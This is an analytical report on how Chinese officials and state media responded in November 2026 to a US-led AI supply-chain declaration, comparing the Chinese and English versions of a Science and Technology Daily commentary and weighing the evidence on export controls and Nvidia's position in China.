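ANI's long account does not mention China. It refers to "hostile actors", economic coercion and non-market practices without naming anyone, much as the founding declaration did.

Journalists were more direct about China. The Financial Times reported on 15 November that the governments would identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). That summary gives the number of governments as nine, not ten, perhaps because one joined late or someone miscounted.

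Other descriptions varied in whether they mentioned China. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, wrote that the agreement was meant to secure the supply chain "against China". Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) put competition with China in its subheading, and Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) put it in the headline. The Nippon.com headline, *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), does not mention China. The summary above Combs' article in the Emirati newspaper The National describes an effort to combat the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology, without identifying who is responsible.

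"Risks involving China" can mean that China might withhold something, as it did when it restricted exports of critical minerals, or that Chinese companies or agencies might obtain something, such as chip designs or shipping data. The signatories address the first risk by finding more suppliers and the second by limiting access. Chinese critics have concentrated on the exclusion and said much less about why other governments might worry about running out of minerals.

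The declaration has opponents outside China too. Maxwell reported that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines were protesting against Pax Silica because of a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Protesters had already gathered outside the US embassy in Manila in August.

### A term agreed with Xi

The State Department's release refers to "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the founding declaration used "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Here the term seems to be just a new name for AI in general, since the supply chains in question already exist.

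The new name came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House said the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

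Less than two months later, American officials used the term in a declaration that China had no part in and that most reporters took to be about China. The Foreign Ministry does not seem to have adopted the term, as Mao spoke of artificial intelligence when she replied the next day.

### Mao Ning's answer

On 16 November, a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao whether the agreement would affect the coming meeting between the Chinese and American presidents, and whether China would raise the agreement there. The exchange is the last in the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026).

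Mao replied that China considers AI "a shared asset of humanity". She said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings", and that all parties should work together to develop and govern AI so that it better serves humanity's common welfare. She said only that "the two sides are in communication" about the presidents' meeting.

Mao had been asked whether the agreement would affect the meeting and whether Xi would raise it, and she answered neither question. She did not name Pax Silica, the United States or any other signatory, and she threatened no response. She also did not mention the protests in the Philippines, which she could have cited as evidence against the initiative.

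The Chinese wording is somewhat sharper than the English. In Zeng (2026), *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (roughly, "Foreign Ministry: the two sides are in communication about the presidents' meeting"), a report for the state-run China News Service, Mao warns against *fengbi paita de xiao quanzi*, or "closed and exclusive small circles". The ministry's translators omitted "closed" and wrote "exclusive groupings", so English readers cannot tell that Guo had used the same expression about Panama in September. Mao also said in Chinese that China has "always" held this view, but the English transcript has only "China believes".

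Zeng's report omits the second half of the question, about whether China would raise the agreement, and so does Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) (roughly, "Foreign Ministry: all parties should jointly promote AI development and governance and should not form closed and exclusive small circles"). The omission makes Mao's reply look less evasive to Chinese readers. Zeng's headline is about contact between the two governments, while Jiemian's is about the small circles, so readers could have thought Beijing was relaxed or annoyed depending on which headline they saw.

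Mao had been blunter four days earlier. On 12 November, the BBC asked her about a spy scandal involving the American chip company Nvidia and about possible further limits on technology exports. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026* (2026), she said the United States should stop inventing stories about Chinese spies as "a pretext for imposing technology restrictions". She could evidently criticize the United States by name in the week before a summit.

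She may have held back on the 16th because there was less to object to. An accusation of spying called for a denial, and export restrictions would do immediate damage, but a non-binding declaration did China no immediate harm. She may also have wanted to protect the first meeting of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents, which Beijing was by then about to host. The same briefing opened with questions about the meeting, which Mao called groundbreaking.

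Lack of information is less likely to explain Mao's general statement than Guo's reply in December 2025, when Guo probably had not seen the founding declaration. EconoTimes had published its summary of the Financial Times report by 6:38 am Beijing time, about nine hours before Jiemian posted Mao's answer, so the ministry had most of a working day to prepare.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met as planned on 19 November in Shenzhen, where both were attending the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and spoke for about an hour. It was their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

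Both sides said AI came up. In the official English account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks, and make sure it "always remains under human control".

*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (roughly, "Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; Yang and Wang, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese account, reports that Trump named agricultural products, energy and "super intelligence" as areas for closer cooperation, a detail the English account leaves out. In the Chinese account, Xi says "artificial intelligence". The difference suggests that Beijing treats "super intelligence", the newer term, as an American expression, whatever the presidents agreed in September.

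The American side described a more specific understanding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's statement about human control is consistent with this, but the Chinese accounts do not mention military use. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) also reports that the two sides agreed on minimum safety guardrails, and that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

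Neither of Xinhua's accounts of the talks mentions the San Francisco Declaration, nor do the reported remarks of Bessent and Trump. These omissions do not show that the declaration was unimportant to the presidents, because the accounts are a poor guide to what they discussed. Washington had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China shortly before the meeting. Xinhua did not mention those restrictions either, although they were a far more immediate problem for Beijing than a non-binding declaration. It reported only that Xi wanted the two sides to address each other's concerns about trade and that the presidents exchanged views on international issues, either of which could cover a complaint about Pax Silica.

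Outside observers were more worried about the chip restrictions. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as threats to the improvement in relations. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to make progress on than AI or semiconductor export controls, and that both governments might prefer to start there. On that view, Xi had little reason to spend part of an hour on the declaration, since Trump could truthfully have said that it imposed no new restrictions.

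## The commentaries of 24 and 25 November

Five days after Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, Science and Technology Daily published the first of three texts on the San Francisco Declaration. All three make the same basic argument, but their wording gives slightly different impressions of what the newspaper objected to.

| Published | Form | Byline |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November, 01:01 | Chinese commentary | Zhang Mengran |
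| 24 November, 14:49 | English version, about 700 words | Staff Reporters |
| 25 November, 15:49 | English text of about 140 words, with a video | Zhang Mengran and Zhong Jianli |

The Chinese commentary ran in the international section, in a column called *Zhengting*. The name means roughly "listening correctly" and seems to play on an idiom for setting the record straight. Neither English version uses the column's name, and Science and Technology Daily's longer one also omits Zhang's, so foreign readers could mistake one journalist's column for the newspaper's collective view. The shorter English version names Zhang and adds Zhong, who also edited it.

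### Zhang's argument

Zhang opens by reporting that the United States and nine Pax Silica participants have agreed to coordinate more closely on sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains. Zhang does not quote the declaration or name any of the nine. Zhang cites the Financial Times to show that the pact targets China, then gives the Foreign Ministry's reply of 16 November. Readers do not learn that India, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE signed, which would have made it harder to present the signatories as a camp with a shared ideology.

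Zhang mainly accuses the signatories of making the AI supply chain a matter of politics and ideology. Zhang argues that they put a "camp label" on the division of labor between industries and attach political conditions to technical cooperation, turning supply chains that should serve innovation into tools of strategic competition.

This argument has some merit, since the signatories did tie economic security to national security, and calling a partner "trusted" is a judgment about its government as well as its products. But Zhang writes as though supply chains had been free of politics until Washington interfered. China had already restricted exports of critical minerals, which gave other governments their own reason to look for new suppliers, and the commentary does not mention minerals.

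Zhang doubts that the declaration can reverse the globalization of AI, and cites two foreign sources. Shattered, a technology site that Zhang describes as both Dutch and American, had written that buying only from allies is usually expensive. In January, the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, had called the founding Pax Silica Declaration a non-binding statement of intent and a political signal rather than a new set of policies. Zhang thinks this signal looks weak compared with an industry that is already global.

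Most of the commentary's case depends on its description of how people build AI. Algorithms improve because developers around the world work together on open-source code, hardware requires suppliers in several countries, and applications need varied markets. Zhang imagines a finished system that combines algorithms from North America, manufacturing from East Asia, ideas about governance from Europe and uses from emerging markets. Zhang argues that politics cannot easily break up an industry that grew this way through the market.

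The description is fair, but it does not show that China is indispensable. Pax Silica has members in all four of the places on Zhang's list. A chip designed by an American company, made in a South Korean factory and used in an Indian hospital would fit the description well without involving China. Zhang also needs to show that China supplies things other countries cannot replace at a reasonable cost. Refined minerals would be the obvious example, but they are also a large part of why the signatories are worried.

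Zhang's commentary does not mention that the signatories count software and knowledge among their sensitive technologies. A government that took this definition literally might restrict work on open-source code with Chinese developers. The definition is probably the best evidence that the pact could disrupt the kind of collaboration Zhang describes.

Zhang then argues that if governments forced China out of their supply chains, costs would rise and each new generation of technology would take longer to develop. Those countries' companies would lose an important market and opportunities to put their products to use. Zhang concludes that excluding China would hold back development without guaranteeing security.

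This follows only if governments try to remove China. The signatories said they wanted additional suppliers and fewer "excessive" dependencies, which is a more modest aim, and Zhang did not explain how pursuing it would lead to China's removal. The warning is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the pact is feeble, since a declaration too weak to change the industry could not do it much harm. Zhang could have argued that the harm would come later, through national export controls and investment rules, but did not.

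### China's openness and its limits

Zhang promises that China will not close its doors because others build walls, and that it will not give others the initiative at the key links in the supply chain. Zhang cites the Global AI Governance Initiative and Chinese support for cooperation between digital industries as evidence of openness. To show resilience, Zhang cites a June Associated Press report on American export controls, which Zhang says found that the controls were helping Chinese chipmakers grow and weakening Nvidia's position in China's market for advanced AI chips.

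The promise to keep the initiative is close to what the ten signatories want for themselves, which is to trade widely while keeping control of the parts of the supply chain they cannot do without. Zhang treats this as prudence when China does it and as bloc politics when the signatories do, but his complaint about politicized supply chains would apply to both. A defender of the commentary might point out that China is protecting only its own industry, whereas Washington is organizing other governments, but that is a difference in method.

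The example of Nvidia also weakens the claim that the AI industry is hard to divide. If Chinese chipmakers grew faster because American chips were harder to get, separate supply chains are at least partly workable. Separation might still be costly and slow for everyone, as Zhang argues elsewhere in the commentary. But Zhang cannot consistently describe separation as nearly impossible and as already benefiting Chinese companies without saying which parts of the industry each claim covers.

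Zhang then moves from supply chains to governance, arguing that a few countries should not be able to decide who takes part in governing AI, or use participation to separate friends from strangers. Zhang supports this with a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on middle powers that take part in several AI organizations without choosing a side.

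The change of subject is abrupt. The declaration is mostly about protecting technology and infrastructure. One of its working groups would discuss policy frameworks, but nothing in ANI's account suggests that the signatories want to decide who else may help govern AI. Zhang's complaint better fits the State Department's draft letter of August, because its drafters wanted countries to choose between AI initiatives. The commentary does not mention the letter.

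Zhang ends by arguing that the United States cannot keep its technological lead by excluding others. In Zhang's view, the more capable a country is, the more it should provide open, stable and predictable "public goods" (benefits that every country can share) instead of using its advantages to hold others back. Zhang seems to concede that the United States is ahead. The principle would also apply to China, another leading AI power. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to leading Chinese models, which would be hard to reconcile with this principle.

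### An earlier and harsher commentary

Much of this argument had already appeared on 19 August, when the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published Zhong Yan's *揭开“硅和平联盟”的虚伪面纱* (2026) (roughly, "Lifting the hypocritical veil of the 'Pax Silica alliance'"). Zhong Yan, which may be a pen name, was responding to the draft letter. The commentary criticized "small circles" and the division of countries into camps, and argued that such methods could not preserve a country's technological advantage. It also described open exchange as the general trend (*dashi*), the same word that appears in Zhang's headline.

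Zhong Yan took a harsher tone, however, and accused Washington of "AI hegemony" and of coercing other countries. Zhang makes neither accusation. Zhong Yan also accused the State Department of breaking its word. Helberg had said publicly in May that Pax Silica was not exclusive and that signatories did not have to choose between the United States and China, but three months later his department was drafting a letter that would have made them choose. The contradiction is specific and fairly easy to check, and would have strengthened Zhang's case.

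Zhong Yan also complained that Pax Silica set strict conditions for entry but offered developing countries no dedicated funding or practical help with the AI infrastructure they lacked. Zhang wrote more generally about barriers to other countries' development. Zhong Yan cited a researcher at the Atlantic Council and an anonymous American official. Zhang cited five Western news organizations and think tanks but no Chinese experts, unlike Global Times, which had relied mostly on Chinese academics and industry figures in June and August.

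### What changes in English

Science and Technology Daily's longer English version follows Zhang's commentary almost paragraph by paragraph. The short text of 25 November keeps only the main claims. Some of the most important differences are below, with Zhang's Chinese translated as literally as possible.

| Zhang's Chinese | Longer English version | Short English text |
|---|---|---|
| closed and exclusive "small circle" | "exclusive blocs" | "exclusive small circle" |
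| politicizing and ideologizing the supply chain | "politicizes and ideologizes" | "politicizing and blockading" |
| forcibly "removing China" from supply chains | "Forcing China's decoupling" | "Forcibly 'excluding China'" |
| one's own companies lose markets | "companies in other countries" lose markets | "their own companies" lose markets |
| a shackle on development | "a constraint on development" | "a shackle on development" |
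| will not give others the initiative at key links | will not "surrender control over critical technologies" | left out |

Official and state-run English texts translated the same Chinese expression in three different ways within ten days, including the Foreign Ministry's "exclusive groupings". A foreign reader who searched for one translation would miss the others.

The longer English version also uses "bloc" for two different Chinese terms, in "exclusive blocs", "bloc-based maneuvering" and "bloc politics". Zhang uses "small circle" for an exclusive clique, and *zhenying*, or "camp", for a side in a larger confrontation. "Bloc" will probably remind English readers of the Cold War, which suits Zhang's complaint about camps. It loses the suggestion of a petty clique, although it is arguably a better description of an initiative with 25 signatories.

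The phrase for removing China, *qu Zhongguohua*, literally means "de-Sinicization". Beijing often uses it to accuse Taiwanese politicians of erasing Chinese identity from schools and public life. Applied to supply chains, it means replacing Chinese parts and suppliers. Zhang puts it in quotation marks and does not use *tuogou*, the usual Chinese word for decoupling.

In the English version this becomes "Forcing China's decoupling from global supply chains", which suggests a bigger and more hostile project than Zhang's Chinese does. A company that bought its cables from Vietnam instead of China would be removing China from its own supply chain, but few people would say it had decoupled China from the world. The English wording also suggests a much bigger project than the declaration's signatories described, since they spoke of finding more suppliers. "Excluding China", in the short text, is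 closer to the original.

The most important change may be to who would suffer. In Chinese, Zhang warns that countries pushing China out would hurt their own companies. In the longer English version, the harm falls on companies "in other countries", which seems to mean anywhere outside China. This weakens the warning to the governments with the most reason to listen, those that signed the declaration. The short text restores the original meaning.

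The translation has smaller problems too. Zhang writes of the division of labor between industries, but the English version has "industrial divisions", which could mean the departments of a company. Zhang also dismissively calls the pact *yi zhi*, "a sheet of paper", while the English has only "a declaration built around bloc politics".

### Foreign sources in the two versions

The English version changes the foreign sources' claims as well as how Zhang introduces them. In Chinese, Zhang writes that buying only from allies "will" push up supply chain costs, whereas in the English version building supply chains exclusively around American allies "could" increase them. The English version gives the article's date, 16 November, but no longer describes Shattered as Dutch and American, so readers have less reason to see the criticism as coming partly from Europe.

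The Elcano Royal Institute's judgment changes more. Zhang reports that the think tank regarded the founding declaration as a political signal and not a new policy, which implies that little would come of it. The English version replaces this with a quotation in which the institute describes shared principles "on which future cooperation will be based" and notes that the initiative still has no way to put them into effect. The quotation still supports Zhang's case, but a reader could take it to mean that the initiative is just beginning and that such a mechanism is on its way.

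This substitution changes what looks feeble in the next sentence, from the "signal" in Chinese to "such 'principles'" in English. The quotation marks around "principles" make the phrase sound sarcastic, as if the newspaper doubted that the signatories had any, whereas Zhang's point was about how little the pact could do.

The English version changes the passage on CSIS in the opposite direction. Zhang writes that many middle powers take part widely in different mechanisms, and that the report therefore concluded the field was still open. The English version drops the conclusion and says these countries "are joining everything". The phrase happens to echo the leaked State Department letter, whose drafters had written in August that being part of everything meant being part of nothing. Foreign readers who remembered the letter might notice the echo, which is absent from Zhang's Chinese.

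### The short text

The short text cites no foreign sources, quotes neither the Financial Times nor the Foreign Ministry, and does not mention China's own initiatives or its promise to keep its doors open. It criticises the declaration but describes what China would prefer only as "open cooperation".

The shorter English version is nevertheless closer to Zhang's Chinese than the longer one in several places, including "small circle", "shackle" and the passage about companies that would lose markets. Its most serious departure is the word "blockading", since neither Zhang's Chinese commentary nor the longer English version accuses the signatories of a blockade. Lin Jian, a Chinese official, had already spoken of technological blockades in July.

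The word "blockade" fits the declaration poorly because the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. It fits American export controls on chips better, but those are separate measures, and several are older than Pax Silica. A foreign reader who saw only the short text could easily believe that ten governments had just agreed to cut China off.

The short text also places more responsibility on the nine partners. In Chinese, Zhang mentions them at the beginning and then mostly criticizes the pact itself or the United States. In the short text, "they" are building the small circle and blockading the supply chain, and "they" includes India and Qatar. Only the last paragraph singles out the United States. This may sound harsher to the partner governments than anything the Foreign Ministry had said, since Mao did not name any of them.

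### Other Chinese coverage

Chinese readers had other ways to learn about the declaration, some of them more informative. On the evening of 16 November the Shanghai news site Guancha published a long report, *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) (roughly, "US signs AI supply chain security declaration with nine countries, EU prepares to follow"), which Phoenix also carried. It was not neutral. Its first sentence said that Washington was recruiting allies and pointing the spear at China, and the report quoted Mao's reply immediately afterwards. But it also named all ten signatories, listed the five working groups and explained what the signatories meant by sensitive technology.

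Guancha also reported two points that Zhang left out. Citing the Financial Times, it said the United States wanted to depend less on the parts of the supply chain that China controls, especially critical minerals such as rare earths. It also said the San Francisco Declaration mainly set out principles and working arrangements, with no common list of controlled technologies and no legally binding system for restricting exports to China. Zhang told readers only that the founding declaration was not binding. This is a serious omission because the newer text has definitions and working groups that the Elcano Royal Institute could not have considered in January.

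Guancha also reported, citing the Financial Times, that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within the week. This makes it less likely that Washington had left them out on purpose. But eight days later Zhang still wrote of nine partners. Guancha said some EU members might be hesitating because they thought Washington's proposed rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. These doubts would have been a useful example for Zhang, but the commentary does not discuss them.

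A few hours later, the finance portal JRJ published a shorter item, *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026; roughly, "Ten countries including the US sign the San Francisco Declaration, through which Washington seeks to reduce supply chain dependence on China"). According to a notice at the end, AI generated the text from third-party data. Many of its sentences are nearly identical to Guancha's, so it is probably not independent coverage. The item omits the European doubts and the caveat about legal force, so an investor who relied on it might have overestimated how soon the declaration could affect Chinese companies.

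On 2 December the Shanghai news outlet The Paper published a more analytical article on Pax Silica, *地缘技术｜打造科技-产业外交新模式* (2026) (roughly, "Geotechnology: building a new model of technology and industry diplomacy"). Its headline treats the initiative as a new way of conducting foreign policy. The article begins with the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, where China announced new cooperation bodies for digital technology, cross-border data flows, clean energy and small and medium-sized businesses. This describes China's alternative more concretely than Zhang's general references to openness do, although only some of the bodies have much to do with AI.

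### One newspaper or a campaign?

The commentaries seem to be a response by Science and Technology Daily alone rather than part of a wider effort. Xinhua, Global Times, China Daily and CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, do not seem to have published commentaries on the declaration between 15 November and early December. It is unclear whether People's Daily did. This is the main reason for caution, because a commentary there would matter more than all three texts in Science and Technology Daily.

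The response to the draft letter in August was much larger. Within five days of the Reuters report, Global Times, China Daily, Qiushi's website and the Foreign Ministry had all responded. In November, Mao answered one question and ordinary news outlets reported the answer. Zhang's column appeared more than a week later.

The difference in scale is understandable. The draft letter threatened to make 35 governments choose between Washington and a Chinese-led organization, while the San Francisco Declaration required nothing of non-signatories. Xi was also about to host Trump when the declaration came out. That could explain a quiet week, but not why the larger outlets apparently stayed quiet after the summit.

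A coordinated campaign would probably also have used more consistent language. In August, officials and newspapers repeated the phrase about taking sides. In November, Science and Technology Daily used different English translations of "small circle" on consecutive days.

There is no clear sign that foreign media picked up any of the three texts. By the time the English versions appeared, most international reports on the declaration were more than a week old, and journalists who wanted a Chinese response already had Mao's, which was shorter and came from the government.

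## Whether the evidence supports the claims about cost and technology

Zhang cites foreign sources for the commentary's main factual claims: the technology site Shattered on cost, the Elcano Royal Institute on the weakness of the pact, and the Associated Press (AP) on chips. The Elcano and AP texts contain what Zhang took from them, but they also contain evidence against parts of Zhang's argument and better evidence for its claims about cost than Zhang used.

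### The cost of doing without China

The claim about cost has the weakest source. Neither version of the commentary gives the Shattered article's title, author or figures. The site does not seem to be widely known, and the article is hard to trace, so it is hard to tell whether it predicted higher costs, as Zhang says, or only described them as possible, as in Science and Technology Daily's English version. Even a firm prediction would be weak support for a claim about a whole industry.

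The claim about cost is plausible. In *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, the consultancy BowerGroupAsia expected supply chains to shift toward allied countries in the short term, "potentially raising costs" for mineral imports, chip factories, data centers and the sites where undersea cables come ashore. It gave no figure, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of what it would cost Pax Silica's members to run the AI supply chain without China. BowerGroupAsia also expected members to receive benefits in return, including advanced chips and relief from some export controls.

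Europe's attempt to make more of its own chips gives a rough idea of the sums involved. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, the January analysis that Zhang cites, says the EU's 2023 Chips Act was meant to raise Europe's share of world production from about 10% to 20% by 2030. The EU and its member states mobilized more than €43 billion, but total investment came to barely €80 billion. Germany offered Intel more than €10 billion toward an advanced factory that Intel never built. Elcano calls the outcome a limited collective success. The proposed Pax Silica fund that Bureaucracy Times mentions is $250 million, roughly half of one percent of what Europe mobilized for one part of the supply chain.

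China's minerals may be harder to replace than its factories. Manufacturers need rare earths, a group of metals, for strong magnets and many electronic parts. According to Elcano, China mines 69% of them and refines almost 90%, with a near monopoly on heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium. The institute sees no quick way to reproduce Chinese refining and expects other countries to depend on China to some extent for at least a decade, even if they build alternatives.

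This supports Zhang's warning much better than the Shattered article does, and it comes from an analysis Zhang had already used for another purpose.

How much a country would pay depends on how much of China's supply it replaces. Suppose a refined metal costs $100 a kilogram from China and $150 from a new plant in Australia. A manufacturer that switched entirely would pay 50% more. If it bought only a fifth of its metal from Australia, it would pay $110 on average, or 10% more, and would still have a supplier if China stopped selling.

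Zhang warns about the full switch, but the signatories asked for something closer to the partial one. The commentary also doesn't discuss how likely a cutoff is or how much damage it would do, and whether the extra $10 is worth paying depends on both.

### Elcano's judgment on the founding declaration

Zhang reports Elcano's view of the founding declaration accurately. Elcano's analysis calls it "a non-binding declaration of intent" and concludes that it is more a political message than a new set of policies. Zhang combines the two judgments and omits only Elcano's qualifiers, "mainly" and "above all".

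The English version is less reliable here because its quotation, about shared principles that still lack an implementation mechanism, does not appear in the Elcano analysis. The quotation may come from another Elcano text.

Elcano argued that the declaration introduced no new policies because Washington already had them, including export controls, investment bans, subsidies and mining agreements. One of the strongest is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to goods that companies abroad make with even a little American technology. Under American pressure, ASML had stopped selling advanced lithography machines to China before Pax Silica existed, and South Korean companies had restricted sales of memory chips and upgrades to their Chinese plants. Zhang presents the declaration as a weak signal, but Elcano thought it signaled strong controls already in place.

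The analysis would have helped Zhang on another point. Elcano wrote that Pax Silica adds "a logic of geopolitical loyalty to the AI economy" and divides countries into allies and clients. Clients can keep buying chips and models, but allies will come first if supplies run short. This is very close to Zhang's complaint about camp labels, and Elcano, a European institute, has no obvious reason to flatter Beijing.

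Some of Elcano's analysis was out of date by November. It attributed India's absence to its lack of the most advanced capabilities and treated the EU as a guest, but both have since signed. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025, which Elcano took as a sign that the United States would sell older technology and keep the newest for its allies. That was a reasonable inference at the time, but Washington tightened its rules again in the week after the San Francisco Declaration.

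Elcano's main judgment has held up better. The definitions and working groups in the November text weaken the objection about implementation, but working groups are only places to negotiate. "A declaration of intent" remains a fair description until a government changes a rule because of a working group.

### Whether a feeble pact can be a blockade

If the pact is only a signal, it is not the blockade described in the short English text from Science and Technology Daily. A US measure introduced within days of the declaration came closer to one. Chan (2026) reported for AP on 19 November, in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, that the Trump administration had issued rules that week restricting remote access to advanced chips through data centers in third countries. Until then, a Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in a country such as Malaysia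 and train a model on them without importing anything. Some American policymakers considered this a loophole.

Beijing called the new rules "economic coercion", which is much harsher than Mao Ning's remark about exclusive groupings. The rules can also do immediate damage, and the United States did not need signatures from nine partners to issue them.

The declaration could still help with enforcement. American officials cannot easily inspect a data center in another country without help from its government, and the signatories say they want to enforce their policies against "undue access" more firmly. Chinese investors already own data centers in Singapore, one of the signatories, according to Elcano. The declaration does not require Singapore to check who is renting its chips, but if Singapore did, the pact would have contributed to a real restriction.

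A defender of the newspaper could therefore argue that the ten governments endorsed a system that shuts China out of some technology. That criticism would be fair, but it is hard to reconcile with Zhang's confidence that the effort cannot succeed.

### Nvidia and the Chinese chipmakers

Zhang's evidence on chips is AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (29 June 2026). Zhang calls it an investigation (*diaocha*), though it is an ordinary business report based on interviews and a brokerage's estimates. It supports the claim that Nvidia has lost ground. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told AP that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors had become "giants".

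Estimates of how much Nvidia lost vary widely. AP used figures from the brokerage Bernstein that put Nvidia and Huawei roughly level in 2025. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported a count of chips shipped, apparently for the same year, that put Nvidia still far ahead.

| Period | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | About 95% | Not given | Huang, in AP |
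| 2025 | About 40% | About 40% | Bernstein, in AP |
| Apparently 2025 | Just under 60% | Nearly 20% | Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 (forecast) | About 8% | About 50% | Bernstein, in AP |

The two estimates for 2025 may measure different things, such as units and revenue. Both show a steep fall from 95%, so Zhang's general point holds whichever is more accurate. But the lowest figure, Nvidia's 8%, was a forecast made before the year ended.

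It is less clear that American controls caused the fall. In its headline, ChinaTechNews credits the controls with boosting Chinese chipmakers, but ABC News ran the same report under a headline that does not mention them, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). According to the report, the controls first held up sales of the H200, and by the time Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it, Beijing had begun encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips.

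According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), American regulators had approved sales of advanced chips to some Chinese companies, but the Chinese authorities did not let those companies buy them. China's own decision therefore contributed to Nvidia's fall in 2026. This is in tension with Zhang's complaint that politics is interfering with a market, because Beijing also restricted its companies' choice of supplier.

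Zhang could reply that China turned away from Nvidia because the earlier controls had shown the risk of relying on an American supplier. This is probably partly true. AP reports that Chinese chipmakers have been trying to become self-sufficient since 2019, when Washington cut Huawei off from some of the most powerful chips and chipmaking machines. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already sought technological self-reliance and restricted foreign companies as domestic ones became more capable. If so, Nvidia might eventually have lost much of the market even without American controls. It is hard to say how much the controls sped up that loss, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

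Other research supports Zhang's reading. In September, Hale (2026) described a study whose finding is given in the article's headline: *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. The word "chokepoints" recalls Science and Technology Daily's 2018 series on technologies that China had to import. If Chinese companies have since learned to make some of them, the newspaper has good reason to be more confident than it was then.

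The commentary's warning that companies would lose an important market is right about Nvidia, but the company has withstood the loss so far. AP reported that Nvidia expected about $91 billion of revenue in May to July, excluding sales of data center computing to China, up from nearly $82 billion in the previous quarter, as demand elsewhere more than made up for the loss. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) still compares the Chinese market's attraction for Huang to that of Tolkien's One Ring. A smaller company that earned most of its money in China could not absorb such a loss so easily.

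### How the controls still constrain China

Market share is also a poor measure of whether export controls work. Suppose that without controls, Chinese companies would buy 100 advanced chips, 95 from Nvidia and five from Huawei. If controls cut Nvidia's sales to five and Huawei's rose to 45, Huawei's share would rise from 5% to 90%. But China would have only half as many chips, and perhaps less capable ones.

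Zhang mentions none of the problems that AP's June report describes under the heading "Nvidia is still vital for Chinese AI". Demand for AI chips in China exceeded supply, and several smuggling cases showed how much buyers wanted Nvidia's. China could not buy Nvidia's most powerful chips or ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. Analysts told AP that Chinese developers still relied on Nvidia chips to train advanced models.

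Huawei has made real progress, but it is hard to measure. The analysts AP consulted thought its Ascend 950 series was roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, argued that one chip in that series, the 950PR, still lagged Nvidia's 2022 H100, and that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's. He credited export controls with much of that gap and expected it to widen, perhaps to 17 times by 2027. Both assessments could be right, because a chip can match a rival in one respect, such as memory, and fall well short in another. But neither is evidence that Huawei has caught up with Nvidia's newest products.

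The number of chips matters as much as their quality, since developers link thousands of them together. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumed generously that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It calculated that even then, Huawei's chips would provide only 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

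The assumption for 2025 was double the highest public estimate at the time. Yet Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips, almost exactly the figure the Council had considered very aggressive. If both counted chips the same way, Huawei did considerably better than most outsiders expected but was still far behind.

The Council's forecast for 2027 deserves more caution. It has Huawei's output growing fivefold while its share falls from 5% to 2%, which would require Nvidia's total computing power to grow more than twelvefold in two years. The Council was arguing for keeping the controls, so it had some reason to prefer a forecast that made them look effective.

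The best recent evidence that the controls hurt China comes from Chinese companies. On 18 November Martin Lau, president of the technology company Tencent, told investors that the new rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to Chan. He said everyone had less advanced computing to work with, and that the rule would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that some of its data center plans abroad might suffer.

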